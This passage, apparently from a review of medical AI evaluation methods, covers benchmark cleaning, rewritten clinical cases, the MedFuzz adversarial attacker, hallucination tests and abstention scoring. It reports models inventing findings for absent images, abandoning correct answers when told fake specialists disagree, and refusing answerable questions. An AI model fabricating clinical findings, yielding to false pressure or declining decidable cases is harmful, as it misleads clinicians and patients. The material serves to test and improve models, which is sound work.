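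GPT-5.1 can score below chance without being misled by the images, because B-Clean deletes questions answered correctly by luck as well as those whose text gives away the answer. Suppose the text of 1,000 five-option questions gives nothing away, and a model can't interpret any of the images and picks the same option with or without them. It gets 200 right by luck. B-Clean deletes those 200, and the model scores 0% on the other 800.

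Suppose instead that the model can read the image in 15% of the questions and gives its usual guess for the rest. It would score 32% on the full benchmark (15% plus a fifth of the remaining 85%) and 15% after cleaning. The baseline for a model that took part in the cleaning may therefore be closer to 0% than to 20%. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is compatible with some use of the images. That score is also only 37 correct answers out of 240, and random guessing would score that low or lower about one time in 20.

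Removing every question that any text-only model answers correctly also removes many good questions, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, even if no question can be answered from the text. With ten models, the figure is 89%.

The published counts suggest that luck played a large part on MicroVQA. Without images, the three models got 456, 468 and 335 questions right. If these successes had been unrelated, about 219 questions would have remained, close to the actual 240. If the text had given away the answers to certain questions, the models should have got the same ones right, and more questions would have remained. The text may let a model rule out some of the options in most questions and then guess. On MedXpertQA-MM, a broader medical benchmark, the same calculation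 predicts 354 remaining questions, but 514 remained, so the models' successes overlapped more.

The choice of candidate models also affects how many questions are deleted. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given 4,751 image questions, not all of them medical, without the images. For 2,190 of them (46.1%), at least one model answered correctly. Leaving out any one model lowered that share to between 38.3% and 45.6%, so a single candidate can account for about a sixth of the deleted questions.

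Asadi and colleagues warn that scores on a cleaned benchmark are only relative and don't apply to models that weren't used in the cleaning. If such a model were tested, the questions it guessed correctly without the image would still count towards its score. Among the models that were used, B-Clean favours those that often decline to answer without an image, because it finds fewer of their correct guesses to remove.

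Filtering can also concentrate faulty questions, since models tend to get those wrong. Wang and colleagues filtered and repaired a set of 4,432 questions, leaving 1,000. Accuracy on these without the image was 5.2%, again below chance. Adding the question text to the image and options lowered accuracy slightly, from 28.5% to 26.6%. The team classified 70 errors by their main cause and attributed 29 to problems with the question or its data.

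A tester who wants to keep the whole benchmark can instead report the four paired outcomes used by Xun and colleagues. Lucky guesses then raise the scores with and without the image by about the same amount, as long as the model answers in both conditions.

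## Rewriting clinical cases and exam questions

Language models that diagnose from written cases can learn shortcuts too. Sudden chest pain in a tall, thin young man is a textbook presentation of pneumothorax, so a model may give that diagnosis regardless of the examination findings. Testers look for these shortcuts by rewriting the case. In an answer-preserving rewrite, they change something that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as the wording, an irrelevant detail or the patient's income. In an answer-changing rewrite, they change a decisive finding so that a different diagnosis becomes correct.

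A good test includes both rewrites that preserve the correct answer and rewrites that change it. On cases it has already solved, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on the first kind and zero on the second. Lotfinia and colleagues used the same logic in their chest X-ray audit when they swapped in images with the same label or the opposite one.

### One invented case, rewritten both ways

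| Version | Case | Right answer | Model that reads only the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A tall, thin man of 24 has sudden chest pain and is short of breath. Breath sounds are absent on the right, and tapping there sounds hollow. | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
| Answer-preserving | The same, plus: "He moved house yesterday and thinks he has pulled a muscle." | Pneumothorax | Pneumothorax |
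| Answer-changing | The same first sentence, then: "Breath sounds are normal, a chest X-ray is clear, and his left calf is swollen and tender." | Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) | Pneumothorax |

Only the edit in the last row reveals the model's shortcut, and that edit is easy to get wrong. If the tester had changed only the breath sounds to normal, pneumothorax would still be a reasonable answer, because a small pneumothorax may not affect breath sounds. Replacing the patient with a woman of 70 recovering from surgery would have changed the correct answer, but it would also have removed the details suspected of triggering the shortcut.

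Language models make both mistakes when they write the edits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) classified 672 failed attempts to rewrite a case so that its answer changed. In 57.3% of them, the edit did not change the answer, and in 26.0% it changed more of the case than necessary. Another 15.5% stated the new answer without changing the clinical facts.

### Building and comparing the pairs

1. The tester chooses cases that the model already solves. The DAS framework, for example, attacks only those questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, that a model has first answered correctly.
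2. The tester writes down what may change. *MamaBench* (2026), a test on maternal and child health, allows five kinds of answer-changing edit: a different symptom, greater severity, a different risk factor, different timing or an additional disease.
3. Someone rewrites the case, changing as little as possible, and also writes a harmless control version of similar length.
4. Clinicians diagnose the rewritten case without seeing the intended answer. The tester drops it if they disagree.
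5. The model answers the original, the control and the rewrite the same number of times, each in a fresh session.
6. The tester compares the answers within each pair.

The repeats in the fifth step matter because accuracy is likely to fall when a model is retested only on cases it solved before. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly every time it is asked. It will answer about 80 correctly the first time. If the tester asks those 80 again unchanged, the model will answer about 64 correctly. A tester who had rewritten the questions before asking them again could mistake the loss of 16 for an effect of the rewriting.

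### Patients who mislead

*Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DyReMe, a set of consultation-style questions in Chinese built from cases in three existing collections. For each case, software looked up a similar disease in medical encyclopedias, and GPT-4.1 used that disease to write one of four traps into the question: a wrong self-diagnosis, a distracting medical history, outside noise or misplaced symptoms. The traps are based on published research on why doctors misdiagnose, not on recorded consultations, although one of the three source collections derives from real consultations.

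GPT-4.1 then rephrased each question in a patient's everyday language. The team gave the model an invented character's speaking style but left out the character's other details, because a detail such as working as a miner would hint at lung disease.

The accuracy score averages how often the right diagnosis is a model's first choice, among its first three and among its first five. GPT-5 fell from 73.8% on the source collections to 67.7% on DyReMe, DeepSeek-V3 from 72.9% to 65.3%, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 67.9% to 57.9%. GPT-5 scored 74.3% under an earlier method that mostly reframes the questions, so rewording alone seems to do little to lower accuracy.

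The traps may not have caused the whole fall. DyReMe contains two to four times as many different diagnoses as the source collections, which the team attributes to adding the similar diseases. If some of those became the right answer, the new questions may also concern harder diseases. Leaving out the traps made the questions easier but also reduced the number of diagnoses, so that experiment can't separate the two explanations.

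DyReMe also scores consistency across several versions of the same case:

consistency = 1 − E / log m

Here m is the number of versions and E is the entropy of the model's diagnoses, which is zero if they are all the same. With four versions, four different diagnoses score 0 and three matching ones score 0.59. Consistency was low for all 12 models the team compared. A high score would not have been reassuring by itself, since a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis four times gets a perfect 1. (The questions also contain planted health rumours, a kind of test that the next section covers.)

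### Changing race, sex or income

For *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 801 US licensing exam questions in which the patient's race, sex and income should not affect the answer. They removed mentions of these attributes and then wrote six versions of each question, one each for a patient described as white, Black, male, female, rich or poor. This produced 4,806 questions, or 2,403 pairs to compare.

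GPT-4.1 wrote the versions used in the main results and was also the least affected of the five models tested. Its accuracy was 14.9 percentage points higher for white patients than for Black patients, 13.2 points higher for rich patients than for poor ones, and 10.9 points higher for men than for women. Qwen-Max had the largest gaps, between 24.7 and 29.1 points.

GPT-4.1 answered 16.2% of the questions (roughly 130) correctly only in the white version. The 14.9-point gap implies that it answered about 1.3% (roughly 10) correctly only in the Black version. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores questions with the same result in both versions and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would. A split of 130 to 10 is far beyond chance.

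But the gap reflects more than race, because Xiao and colleagues told the generator to write a social background that would help the model when the patient was white, male or rich, and one that would push it towards a wrong answer when the patient was Black, female or poor. If a version didn't change the answer of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, the generator could revise it up to twice. On an earlier benchmark that changed only the attribute itself, GPT-4o's gaps were 1.5 points for sex and 4.2 for race, compared with 14.1 and 18.7 on AMQA. The team presents the larger gaps as a sign that AMQA exposes bias better, but the misleading backgrounds could produce much of the difference whatever the patient's race.

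In one published example, such a background also weakens the evidence. A man has hearing loss after chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and the question asks how the responsible drug works. The expected answer is that it cross-links DNA, as the standard drug cisplatin does. In the white version, he was treated at a nationally recognised cancer centre, but in the Black version, his insurance ruled out "certain standard regimens", which makes it less certain that he received cisplatin. GPT-4o still identified cisplatin but chose the wrong mechanism. Four reviewers, two of them with medical training, edited fewer than 100 of the 4,806 versions.

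To separate the effects of the two changes, each background should appear once with a white patient and once with a Black patient. The model is using race if its accuracy changes with the patient's race while the background stays the same, and it is easily misled by social details if its accuracy changes with the background.

### Altering the decisive finding

The largest answer-changing set here is *MedEinst*, with 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. Its cases come from DDXPlus, a synthetic collection that gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. A language model turned each case into a first-person story, then replaced the findings that pointed to the original diagnosis with findings typical of a competing one. *MedEinst* kept a pair if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the new diagnosis correct.

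The main measure, the bias trap rate, is how often a model that diagnoses the original case correctly repeats that diagnosis for the altered case. The paper also reports how often a model gets both cases right, which makes it possible to calculate the rates of the other outcomes. The last three columns below add up to 100%.

| Model | Original diagnosed correctly | Then switched correctly | Repeated the old diagnosis | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
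|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

The table gives little support for *MedEinst*'s conclusion that stronger models are more prone to this error because they rely too much on their first impression. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B switched to the right diagnosis equally often, but GPT-5 had a higher trap rate because more of its mistakes were the old diagnosis. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest trap rate of the 15 single models, but it seldom found the new diagnosis. Trap rates should always be reported with the share of correct switches.

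The low scores on the original cases are also suspicious. The benchmark kept only cases in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its closest alternative differed by less than half a percentage point. This rules out guessing based on how common a disease is, but it may also leave original cases with two nearly equal answers, where an expert might well choose the one marked wrong.

Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and passed 96.1%. A pair was supposed to meet seven criteria to pass, but the lowest pass rate for any single criterion was 94.3%, so the published figures can't all be right. The physicians and the model reviewers were also judging whether a proposed diagnosis was appropriate, which is easier than making one. For every pair, at least one of the two model reviewers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, must have accepted the new diagnosis, but both usually failed to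 reach it on their own.

*MamaBench* avoids some of these problems because experts wrote every case individually, original and altered, and clinicians reviewed them in several stages.

### None of the other answers

A tester can also leave the case unchanged and alter the options, as Gu and colleagues did with image questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was the right choice, and only 68 questions went into the test. Even a mechanical edit evidently needs a clinical check, because many exam questions ask for the best available option, and the second-best may be acceptable once the best is removed.

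All six models did worse on the changed questions, which they answered in March and April 2025. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three lost between 18 and 25. (The published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions and are best ignored.)

Bedi and colleagues are too strict in arguing that a model that reasons through the medicine should score the same on both versions. In the original, a model can pick the option that fits best, while in the changed version it has to be confident enough to reject every option except "none of the other answers". Doctors might lose marks too, but none took the test. A model may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in exams, which would be a real shortcut, but one specific to exams.

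An easy control would be to make another copy of each question in which the same phrase replaces a wrong option, leaving the correct answer in place. If accuracy holds up in that copy, the phrase itself isn't confusing the model, and the loss in the other version comes from the missing answer. The small losses of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length, do fit the team's interpretation.

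### Rewriting until the model fails

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), an early example of automatic rewriting in this field, adapts fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program unexpected input until it breaks. One language model, the attacker, is given the right answer and adds details about the patient that are meant to lead another model, the target, to a wrong one. The details may appeal only to stereotypes or misconceptions and must not change the right answer. After each failed attempt, the attacker receives the target's reasoning and its stated confidence in each option, and tries again, up to five times.

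In one case, a six-year-old boy has jaundice, bone pain and curved red blood cells, which point to sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family was poor, that his parents came from a region where another blood condition (haemoglobin C) was common, that they treated him with herbal remedies, and that he had a sibling with an inherited anaemia. The target changed its answer to haemoglobin C. The sibling's anaemia is medical evidence and not just a stereotype, but the curved cells still establish sickle cell disease.

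The target model's explanations don't reliably reveal what misled it. In about 10% to 20% of successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model's explanation mentioned none of the added details.

Accuracy after a search of this kind is not an estimate of accuracy in practice. If each rewrite has a chance q of producing a wrong answer, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in k tries is

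1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 10%, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 41%. An attacker that learns from its failures should do better. The target models in *MedFuzz* ran at a setting that makes answers to the same question vary, so a model that is right 90% of the time on an unaltered question would also have a 41% chance of at least one wrong answer in five tries. Ness and colleagues repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results, but each run still stopped at the first wrong answer. Even so, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to the average human score of 76.6% after five attempts.

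To check whether an individual success was luck, the team compared it with 30 control rewrites that had the same length and sentence structure but harmless content. The herbal remedies, for example, became "modern medical treatments". They estimated how much each version changed the target's probability of choosing the right answer. The p-value was the share of controls with at least as large a change as the attack. For the boy with sickle cell disease, no control had as large an effect, so p was below 1/30. The other reported p-values range from 0.10 to 0.63, so harmless text often had as large an effect as the attack. Physicians on the team had picked four cases for this check, and correcting for four comparisons lowers the usual 5% threshold to 1.25%, which 30 controls can't reach. With the formula that DeGrave and colleagues used for their marker swaps, it would take at least 79 controls.

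A search is the right tool for finding out whether a failure is possible and what it looks like, but estimating how often it will happen requires a sample of how patients and doctors actually write. Suppose a search finds a damaging rewrite for 40 of 100 questions. If details of that kind appear in 2% of real consultations and mislead the model in half of those, the failure affects 1% of consultations, far below the 40% rate in the search. The search could also miss a common failure that the attacker never thought of.

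AMQA is between the two. The generator searched for versions that changed GPT-4o-mini's answers, and the team then tested other models on the finished set. The other models' scores don't depend on how many attempts were made to mislead each one, but the set contains more misleading cases than a clinic would see.

### Are the rewritten cases plausible?

A common objection to automatic rewriting is that it produces patients or requests that no clinic would see. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies found in a search up to September 2025. They judged the tests plausible in 11 studies, implausible in 19 and mixed in three. Of the 33 studies, 19 involved experts, but only 8 of those had plausible tests.

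Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 were implausible because of what the reviewers call intentional misrepresentation, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong answer is right. Three others did not match any real clinical routine. One of these replaced key medical terms with a mask symbol, whereas a real record would say that the information was unknown or not documented. The remaining study changed a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex.

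Chang and colleagues are right that worst-case attacks and routine use raise different questions, and that a hospital needs evidence on both. Their way of sorting the studies, which they call preliminary, is harder to defend because it depends largely on the tester's intentions. They class *MedFuzz* as deceptive, but the target model receives only the finished text, and a doctor could easily type in a case about a child whose parents use herbal remedies. Similarly, when testers swap a patient's sex, each version describes an ordinary patient and nothing in the input shows that there was a swap. Chang and colleagues also record no expert involvement in *MedFuzz*, although Ness and colleagues describe how physicians among the co-authors reviewed successful attacks.

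It would be more useful to mix rewritten cases with real ones and ask clinicians which could have come from their own practice. The clinicians should also give a diagnosis, because a plausible case can still be ambiguous. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025), which the review counts among the plausible studies, uses questions meant to defeat habitual answers. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, but five physicians averaged only 66%. If the physicians' errors came from unclear questions, some of the models' errors did too, and a tester should remove those questions before attributing errors to a shortcut. If the questions are clear and the physicians gave the same habitual answers, the test is sound, and a model's score should be compared with the physicians' 66% rather than with 100%.

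## Testing for invented findings

Rewritten cases mainly test the diagnosis, but a model that answers in prose can also invent findings, even when its diagnosis is right. Some of these hallucinations come from shortcuts. A model that has learned to associate chest drains with pneumothorax may detect a drain and describe the edge of a collapsed lung when the image shows no collapse.

Hallucinations can also have causes other than shortcuts, such as false information from the user, an image too poor to interpret, or outdated facts the model has learned. A shortcut is more likely to be the cause if the invented finding usually appears with a particular cue in the input, and if the model stops reporting the finding when the tester removes that cue.

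*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains why ordinary training does little to stop a model from filling gaps this way. The lowest training error a model can reach while ignoring the image is higher than the lowest it can reach with the image by

I(A; V | Q)

When a question nearly determines its answer, the image adds almost no further information about that answer, so training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Training data also rarely include blank or wrong images, so the model has few examples from which to learn to decline to answer. Further training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images alone raised the share of blank or wrong images that it treated as the right one from 44.7% to 96.4%.

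Testers provoke invented findings by planting a false detail in a case, asking about an image they never supplied, or degrading the evidence until the model should decline to answer.

### Planting a false detail

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, gave language models 300 simulated, physician-checked cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* quotes invented terms such as "renal stormblood rebound echo". A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the false detail.

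The six models elaborated on invented findings in 66% of responses on average. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. (The study gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", which is inconsistent with GPT-4o's 23%.) Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time, did not significantly improve the results, so randomness in word choice does not fully explain the elaborations.

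This test mainly measures whether a model flags doubtful information from the user. A model that flagged every unfamiliar term would get a perfect score, and a warning prompt may push a model toward doing so. A tester should therefore also run the same cases with a real but rare medical test in place of the invented one, and count how often the model wrongly flags it.

The rate also doesn't measure harm. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models. Forty-five of the questions deliberately named something that doesn't exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was unsupported. They also looked up the models' citations in the PubMed and CrossRef databases, then graded the errors by severity, because a clinician who follows an invented treatment protocol can do more damage than one who looks for an invented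 paper.

### Traps in conversations and case reports

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 4,695 samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted 14 types of trap, including nonexistent drugs, fabricated guidelines and outdated treatments. It rewrote conversations between users and an assistant for one part of the test, and wrote misleading questions about unaltered published case reports for the other. It also wrote roughly four marking criteria per sample. Two physicians reviewed each sample, and DeepSeek-R1 marked the models' answers. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model failed.

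| Model | Conversations | Case reports | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

The two approximate figures follow from the others, which imply that conversations make up about 30% of the combined rate. A different mix of conversations and case reports would change the ranking. Llama 4 Scout did worst on conversations by a wide margin. On case reports, it did about as well as GPT-4.1 overall and better than Qwen3-235B.

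Some of the failures are not hallucinations in the usual sense. One question asks for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist. The criteria require the model to reject the index, avoid inventing values for it and discuss kidney function. A model that meets the first two criteria but doesn't discuss kidney function still gets a hallucination rate of 33%. In another sample, the assistant has already blamed severe chest pain and sweating on stress, and the user asks how best to rest. This tests a different skill, correcting dangerous advice, which is also worth testing.

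Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the models tested. Gemini wrote the questions for the case reports, where it had the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-R1 marked its own answers. To check whether this affected the ranking, a different model and physicians could mark the same sample of answers. Results for rare traps are also less certain. Only 96 samples involve outdated knowledge, which Lu and colleagues single out as a weakness of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout on case reports.

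### Asking about an image that was never supplied

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions cover 20 categories, both medical and general. GPT-5 judged each response, counting it as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time.

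When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models invented findings 90% to 100% of the time. The rate was lower in the companies' chat products than through the programming interface, but it rose to similar levels when the prompt included a statement that there was one attachment. A hospital should therefore test the system with the prompts and interface its staff will use.

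Phantom-0 has only ten questions per category, so it gives a rough estimate of how often a model describes missing images of any single type. If a model describes six of ten chest X-rays that weren't provided, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 31% to 83%.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but the model named a disease more often overall. Heart attack and melanoma were frequent diagnoses. Gap-filling would produce this pattern if training images mostly show something abnormal, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests. But the team also told the model that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, which may have encouraged it to name a disease. An invented normal result can be as dangerous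 as an invented disease. In one example, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and reported no acute abnormality.

A misfiled scan is harder to notice than a missing one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* therefore tests each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Before it was trained to decline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image were right for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images of the same kind and 23.7% of wrong images of a different kind. After training with examples of when to decline, the rates were 0.4%, 24.4% and 3.5%. Testing with black images alone would have made the problem look solved. In a separate experiment, a version trained with valid and black images accepted no black images but 91.6% of wrong ones.

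These rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the responses tended to flag too many as mirages. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 responses. It caught 95.7% of the responses that people considered mirages, but people agreed with only 60.4% of the ones it flagged. They agreed with only 48.3% of those flagged by a text-only judge with the Phantom-0 instructions. That figure may not apply to Phantom-0 itself, which used a stronger judge and contained no wrong images.

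In the same study's image-free test of five newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models answered 48% of questions about radiographs on average and pointed out the missing image in 36%. They answered 86% of multiple-choice questions about microscope images and almost never pointed out the missing image. The remaining responses were empty, and nearly all of them came from GPT-5.5. It returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images but also for 38% of those with images, possibly because of a tight limit on response length. Empty responses may not be refusals, so testers should count them separately.

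Real images without abnormalities are a useful addition. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 vision-language models could spot obvious problems with medical images, such as the wrong body part or orientation. Several models reported anomalies in normal images.

### Right answers with invented reasons

In their sixth stress test, Gu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step on about 100 image questions and checked the explanations by hand. Sometimes a model supported a correct answer with findings that weren't in the image. Other times, a model misread the image at the start and its later reasoning made the error worse. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points.

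The published audit describes types of failure without counting them, so it shows that right answers can come with invented findings but not how often this happens. In one example, the team first told GPT-5 to give only its chosen option, then asked for its reasons. An explanation written later may not describe how the model reached its answer. Even if the invented finding did not influence the answer, it is still a false statement that a doctor might act on.

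Testers can't reliably judge whether an explanation is true by how convincing it sounds. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions never received an image, yet some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A better test is to list every finding in an explanation and have a radiologist check each one against the image. The tester can then report how many of the correct answers have explanations with at least one invented finding.

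### Degrading the evidence

Testers can also make an image gradually worse and see whether the model's confidence falls with its accuracy. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 kinds of degradation and 24,894 questions. For each kind, three radiologists set one level at which the diagnostic signs were still intact and another at which a diagnosis was difficult but possible. The 40 models tested included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the images got worse, accuracy fell but confidence stayed high.

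Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking a model the same question several times and scoring how consistent the answers were. They used the same formula as DyReMe's consistency score, with the number of answer options in place of the number of versions. They called a model overconfident if its average confidence was higher than its accuracy.

Zero is a misleading benchmark for the difference between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model picks the right one of four options 70% of the time on every question and each wrong one 10% of the time. Its answers vary exactly as much as its accuracy warrants, but its confidence score is only 0.32, so the formula makes it look underconfident by 38 points. The change in the difference from clear to degraded images is more informative than its value for either set of images.

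*MedQ-Deg* also doesn't test whether a model declines when it should, since a diagnosis remains possible at both levels. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* lets the model decline. It starts with images that a model has judged correctly and confidently, then adds noise or blur in steps until the image is entirely black. The breaking point is the first step at which confident, correct answers are no more common than if the model always gave the same answer. Only MedGemma could be tested properly. LLaVA-Med had low confidence on nearly every clear image, while Ovis declined nearly all the retinal and radiology questions and gave the same answer for every skin image.

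As noted earlier, the share of images MedGemma still judged at the breaking point ranged from 16% to 100%. Those answers may have been justified. On noisy radiology images, about 80% of its answers at that point were still correct if unsure ones are included, so the images may still have contained some evidence. The 16% figure, for blurred retinal photographs, also depends heavily on how the breaking point is set. It rises to 71.9% if the researchers set that point using all the correctly judged images instead of a balanced sample.

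When shown black retinal images, MedGemma always declined to judge them if the option to decline was listed last, and never did if it was listed first or in the middle. Its apparent caution therefore depended on the order of the options, which a tester who used only one order would have missed.

A stronger test would combine the two designs. Radiologists would mark a further level at which they could no longer make the diagnosis themselves. The model would be correct to decline at that level and to answer at the milder ones.

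### Are answers given without the image easier to overturn?

A doctor could detect a model's guesses by questioning its answers if the model defended guesses less firmly than answers based on the image. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested this on 60 image questions from the Italian state medical exam. They asked each question once with its image and once with a blank white image, then challenged the answer for ten turns. In one challenge, they only asked the model whether it was sure, and in the other, they told it that three specialists had agreed on a different answer. The table shows how often the first challenge changed the answer.

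| Challenge | Questions | With the image | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 56 | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three specialists disagree | 54 | 94.4% | 98.1% |

When asked whether it was sure, the model was no more likely to change answers it had given without the image. It changed eight answers only when it had the image and two only when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

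With so few questions, the study can rule out only large differences. For the invented specialists, the one-sided 95% bound excludes a gap of more than 10.5 points, but the gap could not have exceeded 5.6 points because the model abandoned 94.4% of its answers with the image. A second model, tested on 38 questions, is more informative because it abandoned its answers less often, in 34.2% of cases with the image and 36.8% without. The 95% interval for the difference is −8.7 to 13.9 points.

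A bigger problem is that the model had previously answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly both with and without the image, so its answers may have come from the text even when the image was there. Only four questions clearly needed the image, and the model abandoned its correct answer to all four at the first challenge (95% interval 51% to 100%). The study is fair evidence that how firmly the model held to an answer was not a useful sign of image use for this model on this exam, but it can't settle whether answers that depend on an image are easier or harder to overturn.

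Felizzi and colleagues also report that 99 of 100 changed answers went from right to wrong. This was almost inevitable, because they counted changes only on questions the model had initially answered correctly.

Their results on declining to answer are more worrying. The model remarked on the blank image in 35 of 60 questions but answered 29 of those anyway. It declined only four to six questions in each run, and it dropped all of these refusals under pressure. In one case, it reported that an electrocardiogram was blank, then described an irregular heart rhythm when asked if it was sure. A test of abstention should therefore include at least one follow-up challenge.

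### Scoring abstention

Abstention needs its own score because counting it as right or wrong gives misleading results. If refusals count as errors, a careful model looks worse than one that guesses. This happened to GPT-4o on questions whose images were missing. If the test counts only invented findings, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Testers therefore need both cases the model should answer and cases it should decline, with a separate error rate for each.

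*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports both rates for several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Version | Treats a blank or wrong image as the right one | Declines with the right image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Trained further on valid images | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained on valid, blank and wrong images | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to decline when appropriate | 7.0% | 38.0% |
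| Prompted to check the image first | 0.8% | 71.4% |

The last version almost never accepts a blank or wrong image, but it also refuses most questions it should answer. Training gave a better balance than prompting. Even so, the false refusal rate of the study's full training method ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs that differed only in their random seed. Much of that variation reflects how readily the model declines to answer. When the researchers adjusted two of the runs to the same false refusal rate, the runs' rates of accepting blank or wrong images differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. Models should be compared at the same false refusal rate where possible.

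It also matters which questions a model declines. If it declined at random, its accuracy would fall by

accuracy without the option × share declined

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B answered 47.8% of medical questions correctly when it had no option to decline. With the option, it declined 22.2% of the questions and its accuracy fell to 37.2%. If declined questions were counted as wrong, declining at random would have lowered accuracy by 0.478 × 22.2 = 10.6 percentage points. The actual drop was the same, so the model was no better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. The smaller Qwen3-4B did better, declining 8.6% of the questions and losing 2.3 points, compared with the 4.3 expected from random declining.

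A system can also withhold answers after the model generates them. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) combines several signals into a confidence score for vision-language models. Withholding the least confident 30% of answers cut the remaining mirage risk by more than half. Withholding 30% at random would not have changed the mirage rate among the other answers.

Missing information doesn't always justify a refusal. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) uses clinical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, to test whether models can tell when a judgment is still possible. A previous stroke adds two points and diabetes adds one. If a hospital treats everyone with two points or more, a patient who has had a stroke qualifies whether or not anyone has checked for diabetes. A model that declines to decide in this case is too cautious, but a test that treats every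 gap in the record as a reason to decline would mark its answer correct.

When a model should decline to answer, a tester can also check whether its refusal correctly identifies what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) scores refusals this way, using another model, o4-mini, whose scores matched those of human raters 86% of the time. This distinguishes a model that identifies the missing X-ray from one that gives the same stock refusal to every difficult question.

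## Combining the tests and judging the result

Each test covers one kind of failure, so anyone deciding whether to use a model needs several of them. For example, a model that invents no findings may still rely on a chest drain in the image, and even without that shortcut it may fail on images from a new scanner. Evaluators also need to decide in advance which tests matter and what counts as passing.

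### Starting from the intended use

Suppose an emergency department wants a vision-language model to check chest X-rays for pneumothorax before a doctor is available. Few of its patients will have a chest drain yet, so the tester should first check whether the model relies on the drain to detect pneumothorax. The department's portable machines come from a manufacturer missing from the training data, so the tester also needs images in the style of those machines. Staff attach the X-rays by hand and sometimes forget, so the tester also needs to check whether the model notices when an image is missing. Questions about invented drugs are less urgent here, though they would come first for a chatbot that advises patients.

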